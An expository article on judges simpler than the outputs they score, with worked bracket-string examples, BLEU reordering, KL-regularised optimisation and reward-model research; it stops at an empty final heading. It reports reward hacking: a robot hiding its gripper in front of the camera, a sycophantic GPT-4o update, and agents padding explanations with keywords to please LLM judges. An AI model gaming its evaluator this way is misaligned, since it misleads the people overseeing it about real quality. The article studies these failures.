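# Judges simpler than what they judge: what passes and what the generator learns

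## What a judge can see and what it cannot

A generator is anything that produces outputs for assessment, such as a language model that answers questions, an image model, a student writing essays, or a spammer rewording messages until they get past a filter. A judge is whatever scores or filters those outputs, whether a formula, a trained model, a suite of tests or a person. The target is the set of outputs the designer wants, or the desired distribution of outputs where variety matters. Judges tend to be simpler than targets because checking everything that makes an essay good or a program correct takes too long or costs too much. Designers therefore train, select or screen a generator using a judge that checks only part of what matters.

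Suppose a school wants its pupils to write grammatical English, but can check their work only with a program that counts how often each word appears. The program can compare a pupil's counts with those of ordinary prose, so it will reject a page without verbs or one that repeats "very" two hundred times. But it gives "The dog chased the cat" and "cat the the chased dog" the same good score, because they contain the same words the same number of times. Whatever thresholds the program uses, it will accept both sentences or reject both.

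A judge's features, written φ(y), are the quantities it computes from an output y. The score depends only on these features, so s(y) = g(φ(y)) for some rule g, and two outputs with identical features get the same score whatever g is. An equal-score set contains every output to which a judge gives a particular score. It can include outputs with different features, because g may map different features to the same score. A pass/fail judge, for example, has only two equal-score sets. An unseen quality is a property that the target requires but that does not affect the score. Word order is an unseen quality for the word counter, and English grammar depends heavily on it.

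A judge that ignores the colour of the ink gives blue and black copies of an essay the same score, which does no harm. An equal-score set causes trouble when it holds right and wrong outputs together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge with such sets as a lossy compression of the target. The judge reduces the many things people want, among them truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. The survey uses this to support a hypothesis about why stronger models do more reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score stands for). That hypothesis is open to dispute, but any judge that discards information about the outputs it scores must give some of them the same score.

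### The bracket example

Strings of brackets give a case small enough to treat exactly. The target is the set of strings in which opening and closing brackets nest correctly, as they must in arithmetic or computer code. `(()())` belongs to it and `())(` does not. A string nests correctly when it meets two conditions:

- it has as many closing brackets as opening ones;
- at no point, reading from the left, have the closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones.

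The judge is a program that counts the two symbols and accepts a string if the totals are equal. Its only features are those two totals. It enforces the first condition perfectly but doesn't check the second, so nesting order is an unseen quality. It accepts every correctly nested string, and its only mistakes are accepting some incorrectly nested ones.

### How a score acts on a generator

A judge can influence what comes out of a generator in several ways, and most of them need a score for every output. Where the target is human approval, asking people each time is too slow, and developers train a reward model to stand in for them. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Its training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark from a person or an AI system showing which is better. In the usual formulation, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues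 (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out, the reward model r assigns this probability to answer y₁ beating answer y₂:

exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the marks. Only the difference between two scores matters to the fit.

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n selection. The generator produces n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the generator.

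Reinforcement learning uses a judge's ratings to change the generator. In the loop that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. After many rounds, the model's output has shifted towards whatever gets high ratings. The update uses the rating but not the reasons behind it, so it reinforces two answers with the same score equally.

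Strong optimisation of this kind can carry a model a long way from where it began, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard objective, which in simplified notation is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

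Here π is the generator's current distribution over outputs and π₀ is that of the base model, the generator before any optimisation against the judge. The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the generator puts more probability on outputs the base model rarely produced. A larger β keeps the generator closer to the base model, which limits how far it can change to raise its score. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that without the penalty, language models under reinforcement learning often learned to produce nonsensical text.

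A discriminator is a judge that trains alongside the generator. It learns to tell the generator's outputs from real data, while the generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. Unlike a reward model, which often stays fixed during a training run, a discriminator keeps changing, but its design still limits what it can compute.

### Three faults that look alike

A judge may give a wrong output a high score because it cannot represent the difference between right and wrong, because it can represent the difference but did not learn it from its data, or because it detects the difference but gives it the wrong weight. A designer cannot tell which from the score alone. These problems need very different fixes, and a designer who misidentifies the cause can spend a lot on labels that don't help.

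An expressivity gap exists when no setting of the judge's parameters could separate right outputs from wrong ones. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. More clips from the same angle would have brought more of the same approval. Casper and colleagues make the general point that when people do not see all the relevant facts, the desirability of an output is not a function of what they are shown. OpenAI dealt with the problem by changing the features available to the evaluators, adding thick white lines to the scene so that they could estimate depth.

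An expressivity gap is plainest when a right and a wrong output have identical features. A gap can also arise when the features differ but the judge's formula is too simple to combine them. For example, a judge that adds up points for each word and compares the sum with a pass mark cannot enforce the rule "use exactly one of these two words", however many examples it is trained on. If a text with either word alone passes and a text with neither fails, then each word must add points, so a text with both passes too.

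The bracket task also shows what happens when a judge could learn a distinction but doesn't. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the kind of neural network behind language models) to classify bracket strings as valid or invalid. These networks read the whole string in order, so they had the information that the counting program discards. Half of the million training strings had both equal totals and correct nesting, and the other half had neither. The researchers deliberately left out strings with equal totals but incorrect nesting, which are the only strings on which counting and nesting disagree.

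All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on fresh strings of the kind they had trained on. When tested on 1,000 strings of the kind excluded from training, some networks rejected nearly all of them, as the nesting rule demands, while others accepted nearly all, having in effect learned to count. Networks with two or three layers could do either, depending on their training settings and random seed. Networks of that depth can therefore represent nesting, and those that learned only to count did so because the training data lacked the strings that distinguish the two rules.

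More data fixes this fault only if the competing rules disagree on it. Another million strings of the original kind would have fitted both rules, as the first million did. Casper and colleagues make the same point about reward models, which can fit correctly labelled feedback in many ways even with unlimited data. The direct fix for the bracket classifiers would be to add the missing strings with the right label, because a network that only counts would then get them wrong and training would correct it.

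Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the mix of training strings without including the excluded kind, and trained 100 networks on each mix. With the original mix, average accuracy on the excluded strings was 0.310. When they added strings that nest correctly except for two extra closing brackets at the end, all 100 networks learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.004. When they instead added strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in which the running count of closing brackets was higher for more than half the string, average accuracy rose to 0.497. Every added string was correctly labelled, yet the first addition made the networks much worse judges of the excluded strings.

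It can be hard to tell an expressivity gap from a failure to learn. None of the one-layer networks in the experiment by Li and colleagues learned nesting. Perhaps one layer of that size cannot represent it, or perhaps training never found the right weights. The experiment doesn't prove that no such network could represent nesting, because a proof would have to cover every possible setting of the weights.

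A wrongly weighted judge responds to the quality in question, but other terms in the score outweigh it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had trained it on several reward signals together, and the update added one that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that the changes in combination had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

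A judge that gives too much weight to a superficial feature has a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes AI agents that improved their own prompts using scores from language-model judges. One judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords in the agents' explanations. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those keywords, which added no information but scored well. The project also had trouble getting its judges to generalise. One judge prompt's exact agreement with human labels was 80 per cent on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 repositories.

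An older experiment gives some idea of how much damage the different faults do. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for simulated tasks such as traffic control and sorted them into three types. A misweighted reward contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration. An ontological error substitutes one quantity for another, such as average speed for commuting time. An error of scope measures the right thing in too few places, as when a city monitors only its highways and may push congestion onto local streets. The last two types leave out something the target depends on, so they are close to an expressivity gap.

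With the average-speed reward, larger networks learned to stop a car from merging onto the highway. Traffic already on the highway flowed faster, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its trip. Across the nine rewards, performance on the true objective fell for one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a substituted quantity, and the one with too narrow a scope. A second reward with wrong weights also did harm once training ran long enough. Nine hand-made cases are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that leaving the right quantity out of a reward is more dangerous than giving it the wrong weight.

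### Passing the judge and learning from it

Anyone who relies on a limited judge needs to know how many wrong outputs get past it and how much of the target a generator can learn from it. The leak rate is the share of passing outputs that are off target, and it depends on the generator as well as the judge. The counting program has a leak rate of zero if the generator writes only correctly nested strings, but the rate can be high if the generator places brackets at random. Learning concerns how the generator changes. A generator that starts with unequal bracket totals can learn from the counting program to balance them, but whether its nesting also improves is a separate question.

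A judge that makes no mistakes can still be a poor teacher. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a generator can improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one, though the proof assumes a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for each possible output. Reinforcement learning works from differences in score among the answers a generator is likely to give, so a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly but scores them almost alike gives the generator very little to learn from. In their analysis, the minimum time to reach a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the variance in the scores, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes that minimum ten times longer. Experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the general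 point, and in some of them training on an imperfect reward model gave better results than training on the true reward.

The same split appears when developers choose among existing reward models. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 on a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which required the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. Benchmark scores closely tracked performance in best-of-n selection but predicted results in reinforcement learning less reliably. In reinforcement learning, a high-scoring reward model could give poor results if it was built from a different family of language models than the generator it was training.

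## Counting the wrong outputs that pass

In the bracket task, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 opening or closing brackets. The counting judge passes the 184,756 strings with ten of each kind, but only 16,796 of these nest correctly. The other 167,960 are wrong, so a generator that picks strings uniformly at random has a leak rate of 167,960/184,756, or exactly 10/11.

The judge does worse as strings get longer. Among strings with n opening and n closing brackets, the share that nest correctly is 1/(n+1). With two of each, two of the six possible strings, `(())` and `()()`, are correctly nested. With 100 of each, one string in 101 is.

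The proof matches each wrong string with a string of another kind that is easier to count. A string with equal totals but incorrect nesting has a first point at which the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. Flipping every bracket after that point gives the matching string. In `())(()` the point comes after the third symbol, so the string becomes `())))(`. The part after the point always has one more opening bracket than closing ones, and flipping reverses this, so the new string has n−1 opening brackets and n+1 closing ones. The step can be reversed, because closing brackets must outnumber opening ones somewhere in any string with those totals, and flipping everything after the first such point restores the original. So there are as many wrong strings as ways to place n−1 opening brackets in 2n positions, which is n/(n+1) times the number of ways to place n. For n = 10, there are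 167,960 wrong strings.

### Selection in bits

Bits can measure both how much selection the target requires and how much the judge provides. One bit of selection halves the set of possible outputs, so selecting a set that a random generator hits with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. About one 20-symbol string in 62 nests correctly, so selecting a correct one takes 5.96 bits. The judge passes about one string in 5.7, which provides 2.50 bits. The missing 3.46 bits equal log₂ 11, because one passing string in eleven nests correctly.

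The same relation holds for any judge that passes every right output. If the judge supplies m bits fewer than the target needs, the leak rate is 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, and each further bit of selection doubles the share of passing outputs that are right. The counting judge supplies 42 per cent of the bits the target needs at 20 symbols and 38 per cent (4.15 out of 10.81) at 200, and its share falls towards one third as the strings grow.

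These figures describe how rare right outputs are under random sampling, not how hard the rule is to learn.

### The same judge with different generators

The figure of 10/11 applies to uniform sampling. If a generator produces right strings with probability p and wrong strings with equal totals with probability q, the counting judge's leak rate is q/(p+q). Suppose two generators each nest their brackets correctly 90 per cent of the time. The first makes mistakes only by leaving out a bracket, so the judge rejects every wrong string and the leak rate is zero. The second always writes the right number of each bracket but sometimes in the wrong order, so the judge passes everything it writes and the leak rate is 10 per cent.

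Even a simple constraint on the generator can change the leak rate a lot. Suppose the generator always starts with an opening bracket, ends with a closing one, and fills the other 18 places at random. It can then produce 48,620 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, including all 16,796 correct ones, so the leak rate falls from 91 to 65 per cent with no change to the judge.

The pass rate can also change greatly while the leak rate stays the same. A generator that chooses each symbol independently, with a 90 per cent chance of an opening bracket, passes the judge about six times in a million. With a 50 per cent chance, it passes 17.6 per cent of the time, more than 27,000 times as often. The leak rate is 10/11 in both cases, because within each generator all strings with ten brackets of each kind are equally likely. Training against the judge could move a generator from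 the first setting to the second without improving its nesting.

A leak rate measured on one generator may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for another. Testing a judge on mistakes from last year's model, or on mistakes invented for the test, shows how the judge performs on those mistakes.

### Symbol counts and limited memory

The trouble with counting symbols extends well beyond brackets. Parikh's theorem, which Rohit Parikh proved in 1961, concerns two classes of language. A language here is a set of strings. It is context-free if a grammar can generate it using rules that each replace a single symbol with a string, regardless of what surrounds that symbol. Correctly nested brackets need one such symbol, S, and two rules: replace S with `(S)S`, or replace it with nothing. Most arithmetic expressions have grammars of this kind. A regular language is simpler, because a machine with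 a fixed number of memory states can recognise it by reading each string once from left to right.

The theorem states that every context-free language has exactly the same set of symbol counts as some regular language. For nested brackets, one such regular language consists of `()` repeated any number of times. A generator that produces only these strings covers every pair of totals found in correct strings, so no test of which totals occur can distinguish it from one that produces the full range of nested strings. Its outputs are all correct, but it has lost nearly all the variety in the target, which matters if the designer wants a whole distribution of outputs. A generator that produces only repetitions of `)(` has the same totals, and all of its outputs are wrong.

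A judge that reads the symbols in order can do better, but if its memory is finite, it must still make mistakes once the nesting is deep enough. Suppose it has m memory states. There are m+1 strings made of 0 to m opening brackets, so at least two of them, with i and j brackets (i smaller than j), must leave the judge in the same state. If j closing brackets are then added to both, the string with j opening brackets is right and the one with i is wrong. The judge reads the same ending from the same state, so it gives both the same verdict and must either pass the wrong string or reject the right one.

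Giving a judge with finite memory a perfect count of the totals doesn't solve the problem. For example, a correct string can consist of four long runs of equal length: opening brackets, closing, opening, closing. Moving some opening brackets from the first run to the third keeps the totals equal but breaks the nesting, because closing brackets outnumber opening ones by the end of the second run. A machine with finite memory eventually repeats a cycle of states when it reads a long run of the same symbol. If the runs are long enough, we can choose how many brackets to move so that the first run shrinks and the third grows by a whole number of cycles. The machine then ends in the same state as it did for the correct string, so the judge accepts the wrong one too.

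The designer can choose which kind of mistake such a judge makes. The table compares three judges on 20-symbol strings and gives their leak rates under uniform sampling. The second and third track nesting depth (the number of brackets still open) only up to three. If a string goes deeper before breaking the nesting rule, the second stops checking nesting and the third rejects the string.

| What the judge requires | Strings passed | Right strings passed | Leak rate |
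|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 184,756 | 16,796 | 90.9% |
| Equal totals, and correct nesting until the depth exceeds three | 27,456 | 16,796 | 38.8% |
| Equal totals, correct nesting, and depth never above three | 4,181 | 4,181 | 0% |

The third judge passes no wrong strings, but it rejects 12,615 right ones, three quarters of all the right strings. Its leak rate alone would make it look perfect. A judge with finite memory can avoid all mistakes on strings of up to 20 symbols if it has one state for each depth from zero to ten and one more for strings that have already failed.

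### Reordering a translation without lowering its BLEU score

Machine translation offers a real judge with a similar weakness. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, scores a translation by comparing it with one or more human translations of the same text, called references. It does this by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, the precision pₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also appear in a reference. A limit on repeated matches stops a system from scoring well by writing the same correct word again and again. In its usual form, the score is

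BLEU = BP · exp(¼(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄))

The exponential part is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a system from scoring well by producing only a few safe words. It equals 1 if the translation's length c is greater than the reference length r, and e^(1−r/c) otherwise. With several references, r is the reference length closest to c. Researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score.

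Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, worked out how freely someone could rearrange a translation without lowering its BLEU score. Their example came from a news story about a prisoner called Orejuela. The machine's version reads "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." Counting punctuation marks as words, it has 18 words, 15 of which match the four references. So do 10 of its 17 word pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 runs of four. The closest reference also has 18 words, so there is no brevity penalty, and the sentence alone has a BLEU score of about 0.42.

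A translation of k words has k−1 pairs of neighbouring words. If b of those pairs match a reference, the other k−1−b don't. Cutting the sentence at every pair that doesn't match leaves k−b blocks, which can stand in

(k − b)!

different orders. None of these orders loses a match. A longer run can match a reference only if every pair inside it does, so no matching run crosses a cut. In the example the cuts fall after "calm", "when", "was", "taken", "plane", the first comma and "will". They leave 18 − 10 = 8 blocks, which have 8! = 40,320 orders. One of them is "which will taken to Miami, Florida. he was, Appeared calm to the American plane when", and BLEU scores it no lower than the original.

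The formula gives a minimum, because other rearrangements may also keep the same score. Some of the 40,320 orders may score higher, if two blocks form a new match where they meet. BLEU enforces some word order, whereas a judge that only counted words would give the same score to all of the roughly 1.6 quadrillion possible orders of this sentence.

Changing the words creates more variants. Callison-Burch and colleagues built a version with the same number of matches by taking different n-grams from the four references. It begins "was being led to the calm as he was". Words that match nothing in the references can be replaced without lowering the score, so "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters". BLEU also gives every word equal weight, so leaving out a name lowers the score no more than leaving out "the".

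The researchers applied the formula to the output of the system with the second-highest BLEU score in a 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. Some of its translations had more than 10⁷³ orders. A translation must break into at least 55 blocks to reach that number.

The count shrinks quickly as a translation gets closer to a reference. If the Orejuela sentence had 14 matching pairs, it would have four blocks and 24 orders, and if all 17 pairs matched, it would have only one order. Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "as translations improve spurious variation goes down", but they thought the variation was still unacceptably high in the systems of 2006. But the count depends on how much of a reference's wording a translation shares, so a good translation with different wording can still have a great many orders.

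These numbers also aren't leak rates, because no real system shuffles its blocks at random. The researchers called their argument theoretical for this reason, then looked for cases where BLEU had misjudged real systems.

### The ranking failure of 2005

In one NIST evaluation, human judges rated Arabic-to-English translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how much of the reference's meaning they kept. The entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Across the seven entries that Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted, BLEU explained 14 per cent of the variation in the ratings for meaning (R² = 0.14) and almost none in the ratings for fluency (R² = 0.002). Without the entry that people ranked first, R² rose to 0.87 for meaning and 0.742 for fluency.

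That entry was unusual because people had helped to produce it. English speakers who knew no Arabic chose between machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. The other six entries came from fully automatic systems of one type, trained on the same collection of translated texts, and most were tuned to raise their BLEU scores. BLEU ranked these similar systems fairly well but seriously misranked the entry that was produced differently.

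One sentence shows how this happened. In the reference, Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, "would boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The human-aided entry used "will not attend" and "interfering", and the judges gave it fours and fives. The system that came second by BLEU left out the boycott and got twos and threes. Yet the two sentences had similar numbers of matches, with 27 single words and 20 word pairs for the worse one and 24 and 19 for the better one. BLEU gave the better sentence too little credit for correct wording that wasn't in the references, a kind of mistake the bracket counter never makes.

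To check whether human editing explained the whole failure, Callison-Burch and colleagues also tested Systran, a fully automatic system that translated French into English using hand-written rules. They compared it with a statistical system that they had deliberately weakened, training it on one sixty-fourth of the available data so that its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's. Three people then rated translations of 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. The researchers concluded that BLEU was suitable for following gradual changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems that worked in very different ways.

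### What has replaced BLEU

BLEU was the standard measure of translation quality for over two decades, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), and researchers still report it alongside newer measures. WMT, the field's main annual competition, relies on human evaluation for its official results. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published an automatic ranking of that year's entries in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, but said that human evaluation was more reliable and would supersede it.

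Language models are now the strongest automatic judges for comparing whole translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how well automatic judges agreed with people about which of two systems was better, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Over 14 language pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 and BLEU 0.770. COMET-22, a neural network trained on human ratings, scored 0.709, though it matched BLEU once the researchers excluded translation systems that might have been tuned to such metrics. On single passages, BLEU scored higher than GPT-4.1, 0.543 to 0.489, on a different measure of agreement.

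The newer judges still miss some very bad translations. Some systems at WMT25 wrote Serbian in Latin script instead of the required Cyrillic, or answered in the wrong language or dialect. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each judge identified translations that a human rater had rated below 10 out of 100, using a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. On this measure, a second human rater scored 86 per cent for Serbian, and the best automatic judge scored 74 per cent.

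*Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a system entered in the 2026 WMT that uses a general-purpose language model to score each translation without a reference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses automatic scores to reduce how much human rating is needed. People rate a small sample, an automatic judge scores a much larger one, and the human ratings are used to correct the judge's bias. The proportion saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and automatic score differences, so a correlation of about 0.63 would let researchers reach the same precision with 40 per cent fewer human-rated passages.

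## Unseen qualities that cost nothing stay as the base model had them

A leak rate depends on the generator, and optimising against a judge changes the generator. In the exact solution to the standard training objective, reward minus a KL penalty, outputs that get the same score keep the proportions they had in the base model, so qualities the judge can't detect are as common among those outputs as they were before training.

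The distribution π that maximises E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(φ(y))/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(φ(y))/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls this an exponential tilt of the base model. The tilt multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that grows with the output's score.

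The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(φ(y)) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of the reward, the terms in π₀ cancel and the objective becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Now take two outputs, y₁ and y₂, with the same features. Both get the same multiplying factor, so

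π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)

A judge that counts words gives "The dog chased the cat" and "cat the the chased dog" the same score. If the base model writes the first a thousand times as often as the second, so does the best generator for that judge. The generator's grammar comes entirely from the base model, and changing it would increase the KL penalty without raising the reward. Qualities that take effort to produce can behave differently.

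### How far the counting judge can take a generator

Suppose 40 per cent of a base model's bracket strings have as many opening as closing brackets, and half of those nest correctly, so 20 per cent of all its strings are correct. The counting judge passes strings with equal counts, scoring them 1, and scores all others 0. At the optimum, the share of strings that pass is 0.4e^(1/β) / (0.4e^(1/β) + 0.6), and half of the passing strings are correct for any β. The last column of the table gives the divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

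| Generator | Average reward | Correctly nested | Leak rate | Divergence from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.64 | 32% | 50% | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.83 | 42% | 50% | 0.39 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.97 | 49% | 50% | 0.78 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.92 |

Full optimisation raises the reward from 0.4 to 1 and correctness from 20 to 50 per cent. The generator improves at the real task only because it stops writing strings with unequal totals. A developer who watched only the reward would see a perfect score and might not suspect that half the outputs were wrong. The final divergence of 0.92 nats, or 1.32 bits, is exactly the amount of selection the judge supplies for this generator.

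To get past 50 per cent, the designer needs either a judge that checks more or a better base model. If 90 per cent of the base model's balanced strings nested correctly, the same judge could raise correctness to 90 per cent.

Even a very small KL penalty matters here. Without one, every generator that always balances its totals gets the maximum reward, whether it nests all of its strings or none. Training could then end at either extreme, or at a generator that always produces the same string.

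The result also doesn't guarantee that an unseen quality keeps its overall average. Suppose half of a model's essays contain a semicolon, and the facts are right in 40 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest. A judge that rewards semicolons will push overall accuracy from 50 per cent towards 40, because the generator writes more essays with semicolons and accuracy among those essays stays the same.

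### The same result for best-of-n

Best-of-n selection preserves the same proportions without any training, if it breaks ties at random. Given the scores of n strings drawn from the base model, each string is still a random draw from the base model's outputs with its score. Selection uses only the scores, so this is also true of the winner. Breaking ties in favour of the shortest string would add a feature to the judge and could change the proportions.

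In the bracket example, at least one of n strings passes with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ. Best-of-4 selection therefore returns a balanced string 87 per cent of the time and a correctly nested one 44 per cent of the time. With ten samples the figures are 99.4 and 49.7 per cent, and more samples raise them very little.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) assumes this property in proving that best-of-n selection moves a generator at most log n − (n−1)/n nats from the base model. For ten samples the limit is 1.40 nats. The counting judge moves the generator only 0.88 nats, because many of the ten strings tie and the choice among them is random.

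### Ties give no learning signal

Reinforcement learning needs differences in score, and a judge with few features produces many ties. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models on mathematics, shows the effect clearly. The generator writes a group of answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and each answer i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

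Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every answer in the group has the same score, every numerator is zero and the group has no effect on the reward part of the update. Sixteen balanced strings all tie, even if only eight of them nest correctly.

Ties become common when the judge passes nearly everything or nearly nothing. With groups of 16 and a pass rate of 40 per cent, about three groups in 10,000 tie completely. The share rises to 85 per cent of groups when the pass rate is 99 per cent, and to 98 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent. So a generator whose strings nearly all pass the counting judge learns very little from it, even though half of them are still wrong.

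### Drift in real training

The proof assumes the generator can set the probability of each output freely. But a neural network computes all of its probabilities from one set of parameters. An update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, so unseen qualities can drift.

Ordinary gradient steps can cause drift even without shared parameters. Suppose a generator has a separate parameter θ(y) for each output y and produces y with probability π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). The gradient of the average reward J with respect to θ(y) is π(y) · (r(y) − J). If one passing output has probability 0.3, another has 0.1, and all others fail, with reward 1 for passing and 0 for failing, then J is 0.4 and the gradients for the two passing outputs are 0.18 and 0.06. The ratio of the common output's probability to the rare one's therefore grows, although both earn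 the same reward. A KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratio, but developers often stop training well before then.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the base model's level.

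The penalty depended only on length, so it couldn't have rewarded overconfidence directly. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward redirects optimisation towards other biases correlated with it. If the base model's shorter answers were already more confident and less accurate, the mechanism in the semicolon example would also explain part of the change. Drift through shared parameters could have the same effect.

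### Rare outputs with enormous scores

The KL penalty can also fail to protect quality if the judge makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the judge's error. The error is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

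Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x². The base model then produces an error above 1,000 once in a million outputs. If a generator produced such errors in 1 per cent of its outputs, its average reward would rise by more than 10, while its divergence from the base model would be only 0.08 nats. If it instead produced errors above 100,000 in 0.01 per cent of its outputs, its average reward would still rise by more than 10, but the divergence would fall to 0.0013 nats.

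The generator can get any reward with arbitrarily little divergence by going further into the tail. Nearly all of its outputs stay the same, so their average true value need not improve. In the tilt formula, the sum Z becomes infinite and there is no best distribution. If the probability of an error instead fell as e^(−x), producing errors above 1,000 in 1 per cent of outputs would require about 10 nats of divergence.

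Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then reducing β can raise the average true value without limit. A bounded score also prevents the catastrophic case, so it can't happen with a pass/fail judge.

The researchers then examined actual reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that this reward model was not vulnerable to the catastrophic failure, but the researchers think that real errors probably aren't independent of quality and that future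 rewards could have heavier tails.

Optimising against a judge can make a generator much worse even when the judge's scores are bounded. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a judge that overrates a few bad outputs that the base model rarely produces. Suppose one in a thousand of the base model's outputs is bad, and the judge gives bad outputs 1 and good ones 0. With β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of a bad output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 96 per cent of the optimised generator's outputs are bad. In a test on 1,000 outputs from the base model, the judge would have been wrong about only one on average. The equal-score result doesn't apply here, because the judge scores the bad outputs above the good ones.

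### Learning from a weaker labeller

If the base model supplies what the judge can't see, a strong base model may do well under a poor judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, this typically closed about half the gap between the weak model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that favoured GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. The basic method closed far less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

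EleutherAI, a research group, reproduced the basic effect with open models in 2024, but its attempts to strengthen the effect gave no consistent improvement. The same year, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur explained part of the effect in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They proved that, for problems with squared error, the strong model's error is lower than the weak model's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. The proof assumes, among other things, that the strong model can represent the truth. A strong model that copies all of the weak model's mistakes therefore gains nothing, and it improves when its prior training makes some of those mistakes hard to copy.

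### Spurious rewards

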